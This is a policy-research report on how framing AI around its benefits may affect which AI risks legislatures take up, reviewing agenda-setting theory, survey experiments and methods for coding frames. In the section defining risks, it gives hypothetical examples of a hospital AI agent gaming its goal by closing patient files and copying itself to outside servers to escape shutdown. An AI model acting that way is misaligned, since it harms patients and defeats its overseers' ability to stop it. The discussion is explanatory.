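# How Beneficial-Use Framing Shapes Which AI Risks Reach the Legislative Agenda

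## Agendas, frames and the risks at issue

Parliaments and governments decide which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to act on through consultations, committee inquiries, hearings and bills. Much of what they hear in the process is about the good AI can do in hospitals, schools, farms and factories. This report uses "beneficial-use framing" to mean presenting AI policy mainly as a matter of securing the gains from such uses. Political scientists have no established term for this. Other witnesses and writers warn lawmakers that people could lose the ability to stop an AI system, that criminals or states could use one to cause destruction, or that a system could pursue aims nobody gave it. The evidence is mixed on whether talk of benefits keeps these dangers off the legislative agenda. Political scientists have long studied the broader question of why governments attend to some problems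 and leave others alone.

### Agendas and venues

The American political scientist John Kingdon, whose work underlies much of the field, used "agenda" to mean the subjects to which officials are "paying some serious attention" at a given time. Such an agenda is seldom a written document. A country has several at once, and the university textbook *Public Policy* describes them from wide to narrow. The widest is the agenda universe, which contains every idea that a government could conceivably discuss. The systemic or public agenda is the part of it that people broadly agree deserves attention and that falls within the government's authority. The institutional agenda holds the items "explicitly up for active and serious consideration", which in a legislature are roughly the bills that have gone to a committee. The legislative agenda consists of these bills and the issues that the legislature's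 committees are examining in inquiries and hearings. The narrowest, the decision agenda, holds the few matters that are about to be decided by a vote or ruling.

Most issues never move from one level to the next. About 3 per cent of the bills introduced in a given US Congress become law. Hearings do not guarantee progress either. After two Democrats introduced the Green New Deal in 2019, the House of Representatives held dozens of hearings on climate change, but at the time these had not led to a committee vote.

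Public attention to an issue also does not prove that lawmakers are considering it. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) argue in *A Failure to Communicate* that media scholars have studied the press's influence on the public in great detail but have rarely traced that influence as far as policy. Government action also changes public opinion. In one model that Wolfe built, press coverage affected how quickly a bill moved through Congress but had no direct effect on whether it passed. A year of alarming headlines about AI is therefore weak evidence that any parliament is considering the risks they describe.

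How an issue is treated depends a lot on which institution takes it up. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a chapter of a public policy textbook, Cairney (2011) uses "venue" for the institutions that make authoritative decisions, such as government departments, congressional committees and courts. Groups that fail in one venue often look for a friendlier audience in another, a tactic known as venue shopping. Groups that are doing well in a venue may describe the issue as technical or dull to keep outsiders away. A health committee, whose main concern is hospitals, will ask different questions about AI than a defence committee would.

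### Kingdon's account of how issues get a hearing

Kingdon set out his model in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. As Signé (2026) restates it in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, the model starts from the premise that there are many problems but officials have limited attention and resources. Which problems reach the agenda depends on three streams of activity that run more or less independently.

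In the problem stream, people try to persuade officials that a condition is a problem that calls for action. They use indicators (such as a rising count of incidents), feedback from existing programmes, and focusing events, which are sudden, visible incidents such as an oil spill or an epidemic. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, often for years and often without a particular crisis in mind. Their ideas survive if they look technically feasible, affordable and compatible with prevailing values. The political stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised interests and the make-up of the current government.

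An issue reaches the agenda when someone links a problem to a solution during a "policy window", a short period in which the problem has officials' attention, a workable solution exists and politicians have a motive to adopt it. Kingdon called the people who make this link policy entrepreneurs. They invest time and money in a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that many windows open but most close unused because attention shifts to something else.

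Scholars have adapted Kingdon's multiple streams model for use outside the United States. For parliamentary systems, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg (2024), in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, give political parties far more weight than Kingdon did. They also adjust the political stream for the European Union, because it is unclear whether a European public mood exists. The model's main weakness is that it is loosely defined. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis (2024), in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, concede that researchers have defined "streams" and "windows" inconsistently. Most applications are single case studies, and a determined author can describe almost any law's history as three streams meeting. The model helps observers decide where to look but is less useful for proving why a given issue failed.

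Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's framework to AI by coding 63 strategic documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Nearly all the indicators and focusing events in them concerned economic gains or rivalry with other countries. The documents' general statements gave ethics considerable space, possibly more than it had received for any earlier technology, but often had no specific measure attached. Schiff suggests, tentatively, that many ethical concerns lacked a solution that officials thought feasible or acceptable, which in Kingdon's terms is a gap in the policy stream. Privacy did better, partly because technical fixes seemed possible. The documents predate the public spread of chatbots, and the coding treats "ethics" as a broad category covering fairness, privacy and transparency, so the study does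 not directly measure how officials treat the most severe risks.

Benefit advocates can act on each stream. They can persuade officials that the problem is slow adoption, offer a finished proposal for grants or pilot schemes, and show that a large and respectable constituency wants it. People who worry about losing control of AI systems may be able to persuade officials that there is a problem, but lack a finished proposal and such a constituency. According to theories of limited attention, time spent on one subject also leaves less time for others.

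### What a frame is

Most later work cites or adapts the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame is to select "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular understanding of an issue. A full frame includes a problem definition, a cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy, but many frames include only some of these. People frame things both intentionally and unintentionally.

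Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One response would save 200 for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it.

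For the study of agendas, the more important half of Entman's argument is about omission. Most frames, he writes, "are defined by what they omit as well as include", and an audience that hears only one interpretation will usually reason within it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, he observes, American politicians argued fiercely over whether to go to war at once or try sanctions first, but hardly anyone in the mainstream argued for negotiation. Similarly, witnesses at a hearing may disagree sharply over whether to speed up the adoption of AI in hospitals through grants or through faster approvals, and leave every member with the impression of a full debate even though no one has questioned whether to speed it up.

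Different groups can describe the same AI system accurately while presenting legislators with different problems and remedies. For a model that reads chest X-rays and flags possible cancers, a hospital association might use a benefit frame. It would tell a committee that the model can help with a shortage of radiologists, that patients wait too long because of slow procurement and locked-up data, that patients die because of these delays, and that the government should pay for a national rollout. An industry minister may use a competition frame, which barely mentions patients. In this frame, the model is a test of whether the country can keep up with foreign firms that already sell such tools, which implies that it should fund computing power and favour domestic suppliers. A patient-safety group might start from the fact that developers trained the model mostly on scans from one population,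 so it misses tumours in others while tired doctors defer to it. The group would call for independent testing, monitoring after release and a power to withdraw the product.

The hospital association's testimony is also sector-benefit advocacy, meaning lobbying, submissions or testimony that argue from AI's value to a particular sector. Beneficial-use framing appears mainly in such advocacy, though ministers and officials also use it, sometimes in the questions they put to the public. AI policy researchers have given similar frames other names. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) distinguishes innovation, ethics and competition frames and notes that an "AI safety" frame has recently been gaining ground.

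Someone can mention risks at length and stay within a benefit frame, for instance by treating them as obstacles to adoption. On this argument, the government should make AI trustworthy because the public will not use AI it distrusts. Schiff often found this hybrid in the federal documents. It includes risks, but favours those that put customers off. Entman distinguishes scattering a few opposing facts through a text from challenging its dominant frame, so a paragraph on safety near the end of a submission may change very little. A frame also does not guarantee an effect on readers, because salience depends on what they already believe. A legislator with a settled fear of runaway AI may pass over forty pages on crop yields and remember the one sentence about shutdown.

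### Loss of control, misuse and misalignment

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Suppose a hospital group tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to shorten waiting lists. The agent closes patients' files because that shortens the lists faster than booking appointments. This is misalignment even though nobody attacked the system and the staff can still switch it off.

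Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. In the same hospital, it would begin when the staff revoke the agent's access and find that it has already copied itself to rented servers they cannot reach. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, and so can dependence, where an organisation has handed over so much that it cannot take the work back.

Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that ransomware written with AI is on sale in underground markets, so a criminal with modest skills could buy a program that locks a hospital's records and demand payment. The gravest cases that lawmakers discuss involve attacks on infrastructure and help with biological or chemical weapons.

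These differ from the harms behind most of today's complaints: biased decisions about jobs or loans, fraud with cloned voices, and deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people). The boundary is not sharp, because fraud and deepfakes are also misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, lists AI-generated content and criminal activity under malicious use, along with cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, along with ordinary unreliability. Still, keeping the present harms separate makes it easier to trace what a legislature attends to. They have identifiable victims who can testify, and police, courts and data-protection offices already handle similar cases. A committee can spend a day on deepfakes without considering AI-assisted weapons, and may use up the time it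 had for them. In that case, one kind of risk has displaced another, and talk of benefits was not the cause.

The strength of evidence also varies from one frontier risk to another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes incident records up to August 2026 from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which show that harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets are already occurring. ASIS International, in its account of the February safety report, called loss of control a "hypothesized" risk. By July, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gave the assessment of loss-of-control risk its own heading among research priorities. On biological weapons, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's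 summary, reports substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the danger, and difficulty in curbing misuse without losing useful science. Medical researchers want the same capability that worries security officials. A lawmaker who gives such a risk little time may be responding to thin evidence rather than to framing.

Even when the X-ray model is framed as a risk, its harshest critic would raise missed tumours, bias and liability. A tool that only reads scans gives little reason to ask about loss of control or weapons, which are mainly risks of general-purpose models and agents. An inquiry that takes its examples of AI from particular sectors can therefore be thoroughly critical and still never consider the most severe risks. The choice of examples may affect which risks legislators consider as much as praise for AI's benefits does.

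### From terms of reference to bill

A small research group might believe that companies are giving AI agents access to systems from which the agents would be hard to remove, and want a legal duty on companies to keep a working way to shut them down. In a British-style parliament, the group's concern would typically pass through six stages.

The committee, or the minister or chamber that sets up the inquiry, first writes terms of reference that formally state what the inquiry will examine. In a ministry's consultation, a discussion paper with numbered questions serves the same purpose. If the terms ask how AI can raise productivity in public services, a group concerned about an AI risk can still write in, but officials may treat its submission as out of scope because it does not address that question.

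The committee next takes written submissions. This is the most open stage because almost anyone may send one, though a group of five researchers cannot answer every consultation, as a trade association with a policy staff can. The committee then picks a much smaller number of witnesses for oral evidence from the submissions and its own contacts. The process is looser in the United States, where a congressional hearing usually has a title rather than terms of reference, and the majority party's committee leadership chooses most of the witnesses.

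After the hearings, the committee publishes a report with findings and recommendations. A ministry publishes a summary of what respondents told it. This stage condenses the material most, reducing hundreds of documents to one, and someone must decide whether the shutdown proposal merits a recommendation, a sentence or nothing. The government then responds. British departments aim to reply to a select committee within two months, and they may accept a recommendation, reject it or merely note it. If a bill follows, drafters have to turn "keep a working means of shutdown" into definitions, thresholds and penalties, and members can amend or strike out the result.

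Real cases skip stages and return to earlier ones. Governments introduce bills that no inquiry proposed, and failed bills can return to the stage where people argue over whether a problem exists. The sequence is useful mainly because most of its steps leave documents, so a reader can compare what went into a step with what came out and see where the shutdown duty disappeared.

The disappearance alone does not show what caused it. The group may have had weak evidence or an unworkable draft, deepfakes may have taken its place on the agenda, or the committee may have had no jurisdiction over the companies concerned. To attribute the disappearance to beneficial-use framing, an observer would need to find the risk in the material that reached a stage, find it missing or diminished afterwards, and have some reason to think that the emphasis on benefits caused the change. At which stages, if any,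 does that happen?

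## How attention to benefits could displace attention to risks

Political scientists have several explanations of how one subject can keep another off an agenda without anyone arguing against it. Most of them wrote long before AI policy existed, about American towns, newspapers or federal budgets. Their theories make different predictions about what happens when advocates of AI's benefits become more active, and some imply that talk of danger should win the competition for attention.

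### Issues without an arena

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, treated politics as the management of conflict. He argued that a modern society contains billions of potential conflicts and that a democracy survives because only a few of them grow. An effective way to stop a conflict, he argued, is to give no public body the power to deal with it. He compared institutions to the rules of football, which permit some kinds of violence and punish others, and summed up the general point as "organization is the mobilization of bias", a phrase that later writers took up.

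A ministry that exists to promote industry can easily handle a dispute over grants for AI in factories, but it has no obvious official to hear a research group's complaint about AI agents that nobody can shut down. If lobbying for AI's benefits leads a government to set up adoption funds and sector panels, Schattschneider's reasoning implies that arguments about grants will multiply while there is still no body to consider a duty to ensure that AI agents can be shut down, even if nobody in the new bodies is hostile to that duty.

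Schattschneider also thought that more intense conflicts displace less intense ones. He wrote that the greatest hazard to any cause is a "flank attack" from bigger, unrelated competitors for the public's attention. If so, the research group should worry less about a software firm's rebuttal than about a national row over hospital waiting lists. But the same idea counts against the claim that attention to benefits displaces attention to risks. Hardly anyone opposes better cancer detection, so praising it causes little conflict, and a fierce quarrel about runaway machines should easily displace it. Advocates of AI's benefits would compete strongly for attention mainly when they turn their case into a contest, such as a race against a foreign rival. Schattschneider considered nationalism the most divisive force in the world of 1957 and believed that it shaped every other conflict. The emphasis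 on foreign competition that Schiff found in US federal documents is therefore probably a greater threat to the research group than testimony about crop yields. Schattschneider offered these ideas as a way of looking at politics and said that nobody could prove them.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) built on the phrase about bias. It defined "nondecision-making" as the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A nondecision-making situation exists when dominant values, accepted rules, power relations and force, alone or in combination, prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision.

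In their study of Springdale, a small American town, Vidich and Bensman describe school administrators who had serious grievances but never raised them, so no one ever ruled against them. They kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. The counterpart in AI policy would be a research group that reads a consultation paper on speeding up adoption and decides not to spend a week answering it.

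On this account, growing benefit advocacy reduces the number of warnings that officials receive, and it may also soften the rest. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed from the political theorist Carl Friedrich a "rule of anticipated reactions", under which people adjust their requests to the response they expect. A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like may get all of them passed without having any power over Congress. Similarly, a group that expects officials to be unreceptive may ask for "assurance that builds user confidence" when it wants a legal duty to keep a working off-switch. An observer who knows the group's aims only from its submission would conclude that it got most of what it wanted.

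An obvious objection is that nobody can observe a non-event. Bachrach and Baratz replied that an observer can identify the latent issue and the bias, and study how one affects the other. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique in the same journal, makes the more damaging criticism that their concept does not distinguish covert control from a general bias in the system. A trade association might privately persuade a minister to cut a question about shutdown from a discussion paper, or the official drafting it might never think of the question. Either way, the published paper would omit it. Only drafts, emails or interviews could show which had happened, and only the trade association's intervention would be displacement by advocacy in the full sense.

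Bachrach and Baratz also expect that when an issue long kept off the agenda does reach it, opponents will openly and deliberately use the existing bias against it. This prediction is easier to check. If it is right, sector lobbies that ignored a risk for years should start arguing against regulating it soon after a bill appears.

### Limited room

Other writers treat attention itself as the scarce resource. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, modelled the press and other public forums as "arenas" with finite carrying capacities, in which problems and their promoters compete to enter and then to stay. Problems need sustained drama to stay. Events in one arena also affect others, so a problem can grow quickly. According to a summary quoted on the website *Celebrity status*, a few problems become famous, a larger number survive because professionals and activists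 keep them going, and most remain on the margins.

Under Hilgartner and Bosk's model, more advocacy for AI's benefits will leave less room for its risks if AI has a fixed number of places on the agenda, such as one committee inquiry every two years. If the advocacy persuades parliament to hold more inquiries on AI, the risks could gain room. The need for drama could favour either side, because extinction is far more dramatic than a shorter queue for X-rays, but a danger that has not yet happened produces few new events. Hilgartner and Bosk also distinguish concern for problems that affect people directly from the "surplus compassion" left over for everything else. Waiting for a scan directly affects many legislators' constituents, whereas loss of control over AI still affects almost nobody in a way that they could describe at a public meeting.

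Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, took the idea furthest by arguing that agenda-setting is a zero-sum game, in which an issue rises only at the expense of others. A network newscast at the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. Critics complained that pollsters who ask for only one or two important problems create the scarcity they measure, but Zhu noted that people who may name as many as they like still average no more than four or five. Politicians, he added, face the same limits and see more issues every day than the public does. He expressed the competition in an equation:

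ΔP = b Σ(M × Q) − c Σ(N × P)

ΔP is the change in the percentage of the public who name an issue as the country's most important problem. M, Q, N and P are all measured in the previous period. M is news coverage of the issue, Q is the percentage worried about a rival issue, N is coverage of that rival, and P is the percentage already worried about the main issue. The sums run over all the rivals, and b and c are weights to estimate from data. Through coverage, an issue can gain only people who are currently worried about something else, and it loses people when its rivals get coverage.

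Zhu tested the model on the US budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession between June 1990 and April 1991. He combined 16 national polls with counts of front-page stories in *The New York Times* and stories on three television networks' evening news. War news drew people's attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Deficit news drew attention away from the war around the federal government shutdown in October, and war news regained the advantage as the fighting approached.

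Four of the six relationships fitted the zero-sum prediction. In the other two, coverage of the deficit and of the war increased concern about the recession, which Zhu attributed to reporters often speculating about the damage that either could do to the economy. The three issues accounted for only about 40 per cent of poll answers, and the data were national totals, so Zhu could not show that individuals had switched from one worry to another. Three decades later, Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020. They again found an essentially competitive agenda, and the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed. Issues about material concerns tended to compete, while those involving postmaterialist values were more likely to rise together.

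Benefits and risks are usually two ways of talking about the same issue. If they were separate issues, Zhu's equation would predict that an extra hour for one is lost to the other. The recession result shows that coverage of one subject can raise concern about another when speakers connect them, as a witness does when explaining why nurses do not trust a diagnostic tool. The evidence is also about public concern rather than legislative attention, and a parliamentary committee can add a sitting day more easily than a broadcaster could add ten minutes to the evening news.

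### Long silence and sudden change

In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) start from the observation that governments have more information than they have the attention to interpret. Lobbyists, agencies, scientists and citizens supply it without being asked, partly because their competitors will do so if they don't. Policy subsystems, the networks of officials, lawmakers and interest groups that handle a particular area, work with incomplete models of their subject and discard information that seems irrelevant under those models. Those in charge of American pesticide policy, for example, once ignored environmental damage while they pursued higher farm production.

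*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), by the same two political scientists, describes a decision-maker who acts on a rough index, a weighted sum of many indicators. Policy would adjust smoothly to the world if the weights tracked relevance and reliability, but they argue that weights can stay low for years and then jump. Before the press published photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, policymakers had plenty of information pointing to problems there but treated it as irrelevant. They gave it more weight as soon as the photographs appeared. Annual changes in US budget figures from 1947 to 2003 fit this pattern, clustering far more tightly around small adjustments than a bell curve would allow and also including more huge jumps.

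Applied to AI, this account predicts that a subsystem devoted to adoption will give heavy weight to productivity figures and almost none to reports of agents evading controls, though the weight given to those reports may later rise abruptly, perhaps after a focusing event. Short records are therefore hard to interpret. Researchers would conclude that displacement had succeeded if their data ended a month before the jump, but might conclude that benefit advocacy had never mattered if the data ended a month after it. Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, thought that the link between this way of processing information and bursts of government attention still lacked direct support. They tested it on US congressional hearings, using news coverage as the incoming information, and reported that attention does not rise in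 simple proportion to coverage.

### Three patterns to look for

The theories allow three hypotheses about what happens to talk of risk when benefit advocacy increases. Under displacement, talk of risk falls. Under coexistence, both grow. Under carriage, benefit advocates raise risks themselves, because they believe that people will not adopt systems they distrust.

Displacement is easily confused with coexistence. Suppose a committee spends ten days a year on AI, six on benefits and four on risks. If it spends nine days on benefits and one on risks after a lobbying campaign, the pattern is displacement, though one year's change would not prove its cause. Suppose instead that the campaign makes AI a fashionable subject, and the committee spends 20 days on it, 15 on benefits and five on risks. Risk's share of attention has fallen from 40 per cent to 25 per cent, but members have spent one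 more day on it. This is coexistence, and a researcher who reported only shares would call it displacement. Researchers therefore need the raw amounts as well, whichever method they use to compute shares. There is still a reasonable case for caring about the share, because if members remember general impressions, five days among 20 may influence them less than four among ten.

If carriage occurs, risks would appear in material that promotes AI's benefits. For example, a hospital association might write that nurses refuse to use a tool they cannot override, and ask for independent tests and an off-switch so that hospitals will buy it. Members might then question the health minister about override controls during a session on waiting lists. An observer could distinguish carriage from two separate campaigns running at the same time by looking for risks in documents that mainly ask for more adoption,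 and checking whether the committee took up the subject through those documents. The argument from trust also entered British parliamentary debate in 2026.

Carriage may bring unreliability and bias onto the agenda but leave out loss of control. The hospital's off-switch covers one tool on one ward. A duty on AI developers to be able to stop an agent that has copied itself elsewhere is a different proposal, and hospitals have little commercial reason to ask for it. A tally that puts everything under "risk" would miss this difference. The hypotheses can all be true at the same time of different risks, much as Zhu found both competition and attraction among three issues in the same ten months.

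### What can happen to a risk

A shutdown duty proposed by a small research group might never come up in an inquiry. If it does, the committee might drop it without comment, reject it with reasons, or adopt it.

Only the two silent outcomes, in which nobody raises the risk or the committee drops it without comment, can count as displacement. Bachrach and Baratz separated non-decisions from "deciding not to act" for the same reason, since a committee that hears a case and rejects it has had the issue on its agenda. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee that judged warnings about human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee also said it could not rule out catastrophic risks, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. Campaigners who disagree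 with this judgement can read it and respond to it.

Beneficial-use framing might still have shaped such a judgement. Members who have spent a month hearing about lives saved may find "this would slow adoption" a sufficient reason to reject a safety duty. This effect on how members decide deserves separate study, but it is different from keeping the question away from them. The distinction is less clear in practice. A committee that writes "We heard a range of views on longer-term risks" has formally mentioned those risks, but it has given the research group nothing to reply to, so they count as dropped.

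Most proposals on any subject get no response, so a neglected risk does not by itself show that benefit advocacy displaced it. That depends on what would have happened with less advocacy, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can instead look at close comparisons, such as the same committee before the lobbying began, a similar parliament where the lobbying was weaker, or another committee that took up AI in the same year under a different title.

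Another check is to compare how often an official summary mentions risk proposals and benefit proposals. If it mentions 10% of each, lack of space probably explains both low rates. If it mentions 10% of risk proposals and 40% of benefit proposals, the gap needs explaining, though better drafting of the benefit proposals could produce it as easily as a favourable frame.

If nobody raised a risk during an inquiry, evidence that it was displaced has to come from outside the inquiry. Bachrach and Baratz require a latent issue, so the silence counts as suppression only if someone held the concern while the inquiry was open, such as a scientist writing in a journal or a member of another parliament.

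### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The best-known displacement claim about AI is that warnings of human extinction, rather than attention to benefits, distract from bias, misinformation and other harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday while AI poses risks today, and a similar *Washington Post* article from a week later. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a version of the claim from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave documented social and environmental harms less visible.

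The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has the same structure as the argument that attention to benefits displaces attention to risks, and so the same weak points. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the extinction argument into two steps. Talk of extinction has certain effects, including more hype and investment, and these effects draw effort away from present harms. Each step needs its own evidence. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the increase in investment, which is that ChatGPT caused it and the investment then caused the worry about extinction. It accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. The ChatGPT explanation also applies to benefit advocacy, because a popular new product can prompt lobbying by hospitals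 and warnings from scientists in the same month without either affecting the other.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on individuals. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each experimental group saw five news headlines with their opening text, all about catastrophic risks, all about immediate harms or all about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The June experiment used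 all three measures, and the earlier two each used only some of them.

The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. The headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points in February, but the rise in June was smaller and not significant after correction for the number of tests. The only sign of distraction came in May, when participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. In the larger June experiment, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero. Across all the groups in June, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

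That is good evidence against the idea that hearing about one danger automatically makes people care less about another. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less watchful about current ones. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws a broader conclusion, citing the study to say that the distraction claim is simply untrue.

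Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are weak evidence about agendas because participants could rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a committee chair with limited hearing time has to choose. Some participants also ranked outcomes, which does force a choice, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. It also reports regression results only for the headlines about catastrophe. The five headlines about benefits are the ones relevant to beneficial-use framing, and the article does not estimate whether they reduced worry about loss of control or present harms. The data are public, so other researchers could estimate this.

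Because these experiments assign headlines at random, they can show that the headlines, and not some event in the news, caused the differences between groups, which a count of hearing transcripts cannot do. They measure how people respond just after reading something, and if reading about cures turned out to dull the public's concern about misuse, it would probably dull legislators' concern too. But an experiment on the public leaves out most of what decides a committee's agenda, such as staff who filter the post, party instructions, months of repeated lobbying and the chair's choice of witnesses. A committee could spend a whole session on hospital procurement even if every member stayed just as worried about loss of control. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the result as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but leaves open the question of institutional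 agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

### Swedish opinion pages up to 2023

A Swedish study is closer to politics, because politicians wrote some of the articles it covers. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched a press archive for opinion articles mentioning AI, published between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three academics recorded whether a risk was part of each article's core argument. They found a short-term risk, such as unreliable facial recognition, in 31 articles, a long-term or existential risk in 11, and no risk in 32.

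No politician in the sample wrote about long-term risk. Three of their articles concerned short-term risks, and nine made no core argument about risk. Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk. A single mathematician wrote four, and computer scientists wrote none. Both kinds of risk article became more frequent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but short-term articles increased much more. This is more consistent with the two concerns coexisting than with talk of extinction crowding out present harms, though the evidence is a small number of articles from a debate that was then less than a year old.

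Opinion pages are a poor guide to what a parliament discusses, so the politicians' silence there on long-term risk is weak evidence that nobody raises it in parliament. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that the European Union was making the important decisions for Sweden, which gives Swedish politicians a reason to write less about regulation whatever they think of the danger. Their "no risk" category also mixes praise for AI with neutral explanations of what it is, so it does not measure how much people promote AI's benefits.

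They contrast Sweden with Canada, where Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) argued that mainstream journalists had been "freezing out" controversies over AI. In their account, reporters deferred to technical experts, and the overall effect was to help promote Canada's AI industry as a national cause. Of the press studies, this one comes closest to describing a non-decision that results from beneficial-use framing. Comparing coverage of the same controversies in countries without a national AI industry to promote would help show whether the framing was responsible.

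## Measuring frames in submissions and hearing records

Displacement, coexistence and carriage differ in how much people say about AI's risks and benefits, and in when they say it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to identify the frame in each speech or submission and count the results. Researchers can identify frames by reading the texts, searching them for words or asking a language model, and they make different mistakes with each method.

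Researchers also have to decide what to count. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes 4,325 responses to a European Union consultation on online consumer protection. About 94 per cent were short entries typed into a web form, and the rest came with documents of several pages. Counting submissions gives a one-line complaint the same weight as a trade association's position paper, while counting pages lets the association outweigh hundreds of citizens.

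### Hand coding

In hand coding, researchers read a sample of texts and write a codebook that defines each frame, with examples. At least two people apply it independently, compare results, discuss their disagreements and try again. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, did this for American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of them defined seven frames, using Entman's four elements, and labelled 100 articles. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

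κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of labels on which two people agree and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first round the two coders agreed on 86 per cent of labels, a kappa of 0.57. After discussion they agreed on 95 per cent, a kappa of 0.84.

The correction for chance matters most for rare subjects, and loss of control is usually one. Suppose two people read 100 statements from a hearing. Each marks five as about loss of control, but they have only two in common. They agree on 94 of the 100, because both left 92 unmarked. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 90, so kappa is only 0.37. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) recoded texts from 14 political science studies for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* and found this problem in four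 of them. In those four, people agreed on more than 85 per cent of labels, but Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of coders, was below 0.45.

Vague coding rules cause much of the disagreement between coders. For one of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, and alpha among the same three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. In AI hearings, the difficult mixed case is a witness who says that the government must make AI safe so that patients will use it. A codebook could count this statement as risk, benefit or both, but researchers can detect carriage only if it is counted as both.

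Agreement between coders is also imperfect evidence, because they can share a reading that the texts do not support. Kunjar and colleagues warn of "coder frames", which come from the researchers' own first impressions. For example, two coders who both expect industry to play down danger may both see this in submissions where it is absent.

### Keyword dictionaries

A dictionary is a list of words that stand for a frame. The researcher writes the list, has a computer find every text that contains any of the words, and reads samples of the texts it did and did not return. Precision is the fraction of returned texts that use the frame, and recall is the fraction of texts using the frame that the search returned. A search for "shutdown" in congressional records would return speeches about closed federal offices and miss a witness who says that nobody could turn an AI system off.

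Dictionaries can miss many relevant texts and flag many irrelevant ones. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a dictionary with a language-model classifier on people's conversations with AI. The dictionary found about half of the conversations that the classifier had labelled political, and flagged many that the classifier had not. Word counts also ignore order, so "we are supportive of AI in education" looks almost the same as its negation. They identify a text's subject better than its framing. A simple word-count model that Kunjar and colleagues trained on hand-labelled articles reached a kappa of 0.90 when deciding whether an article was about mpox, but 0.28 when deciding how the article framed it.

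For that reason, some researchers use dictionaries only to narrow the search. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) started with 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026. They used broad word lists on AI and automation to select 19,411 speeches, then used a language model to identify the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. They made the lists broad because a later step can remove an irrelevant speech but cannot recover one that the search missed.

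### Classification by language models

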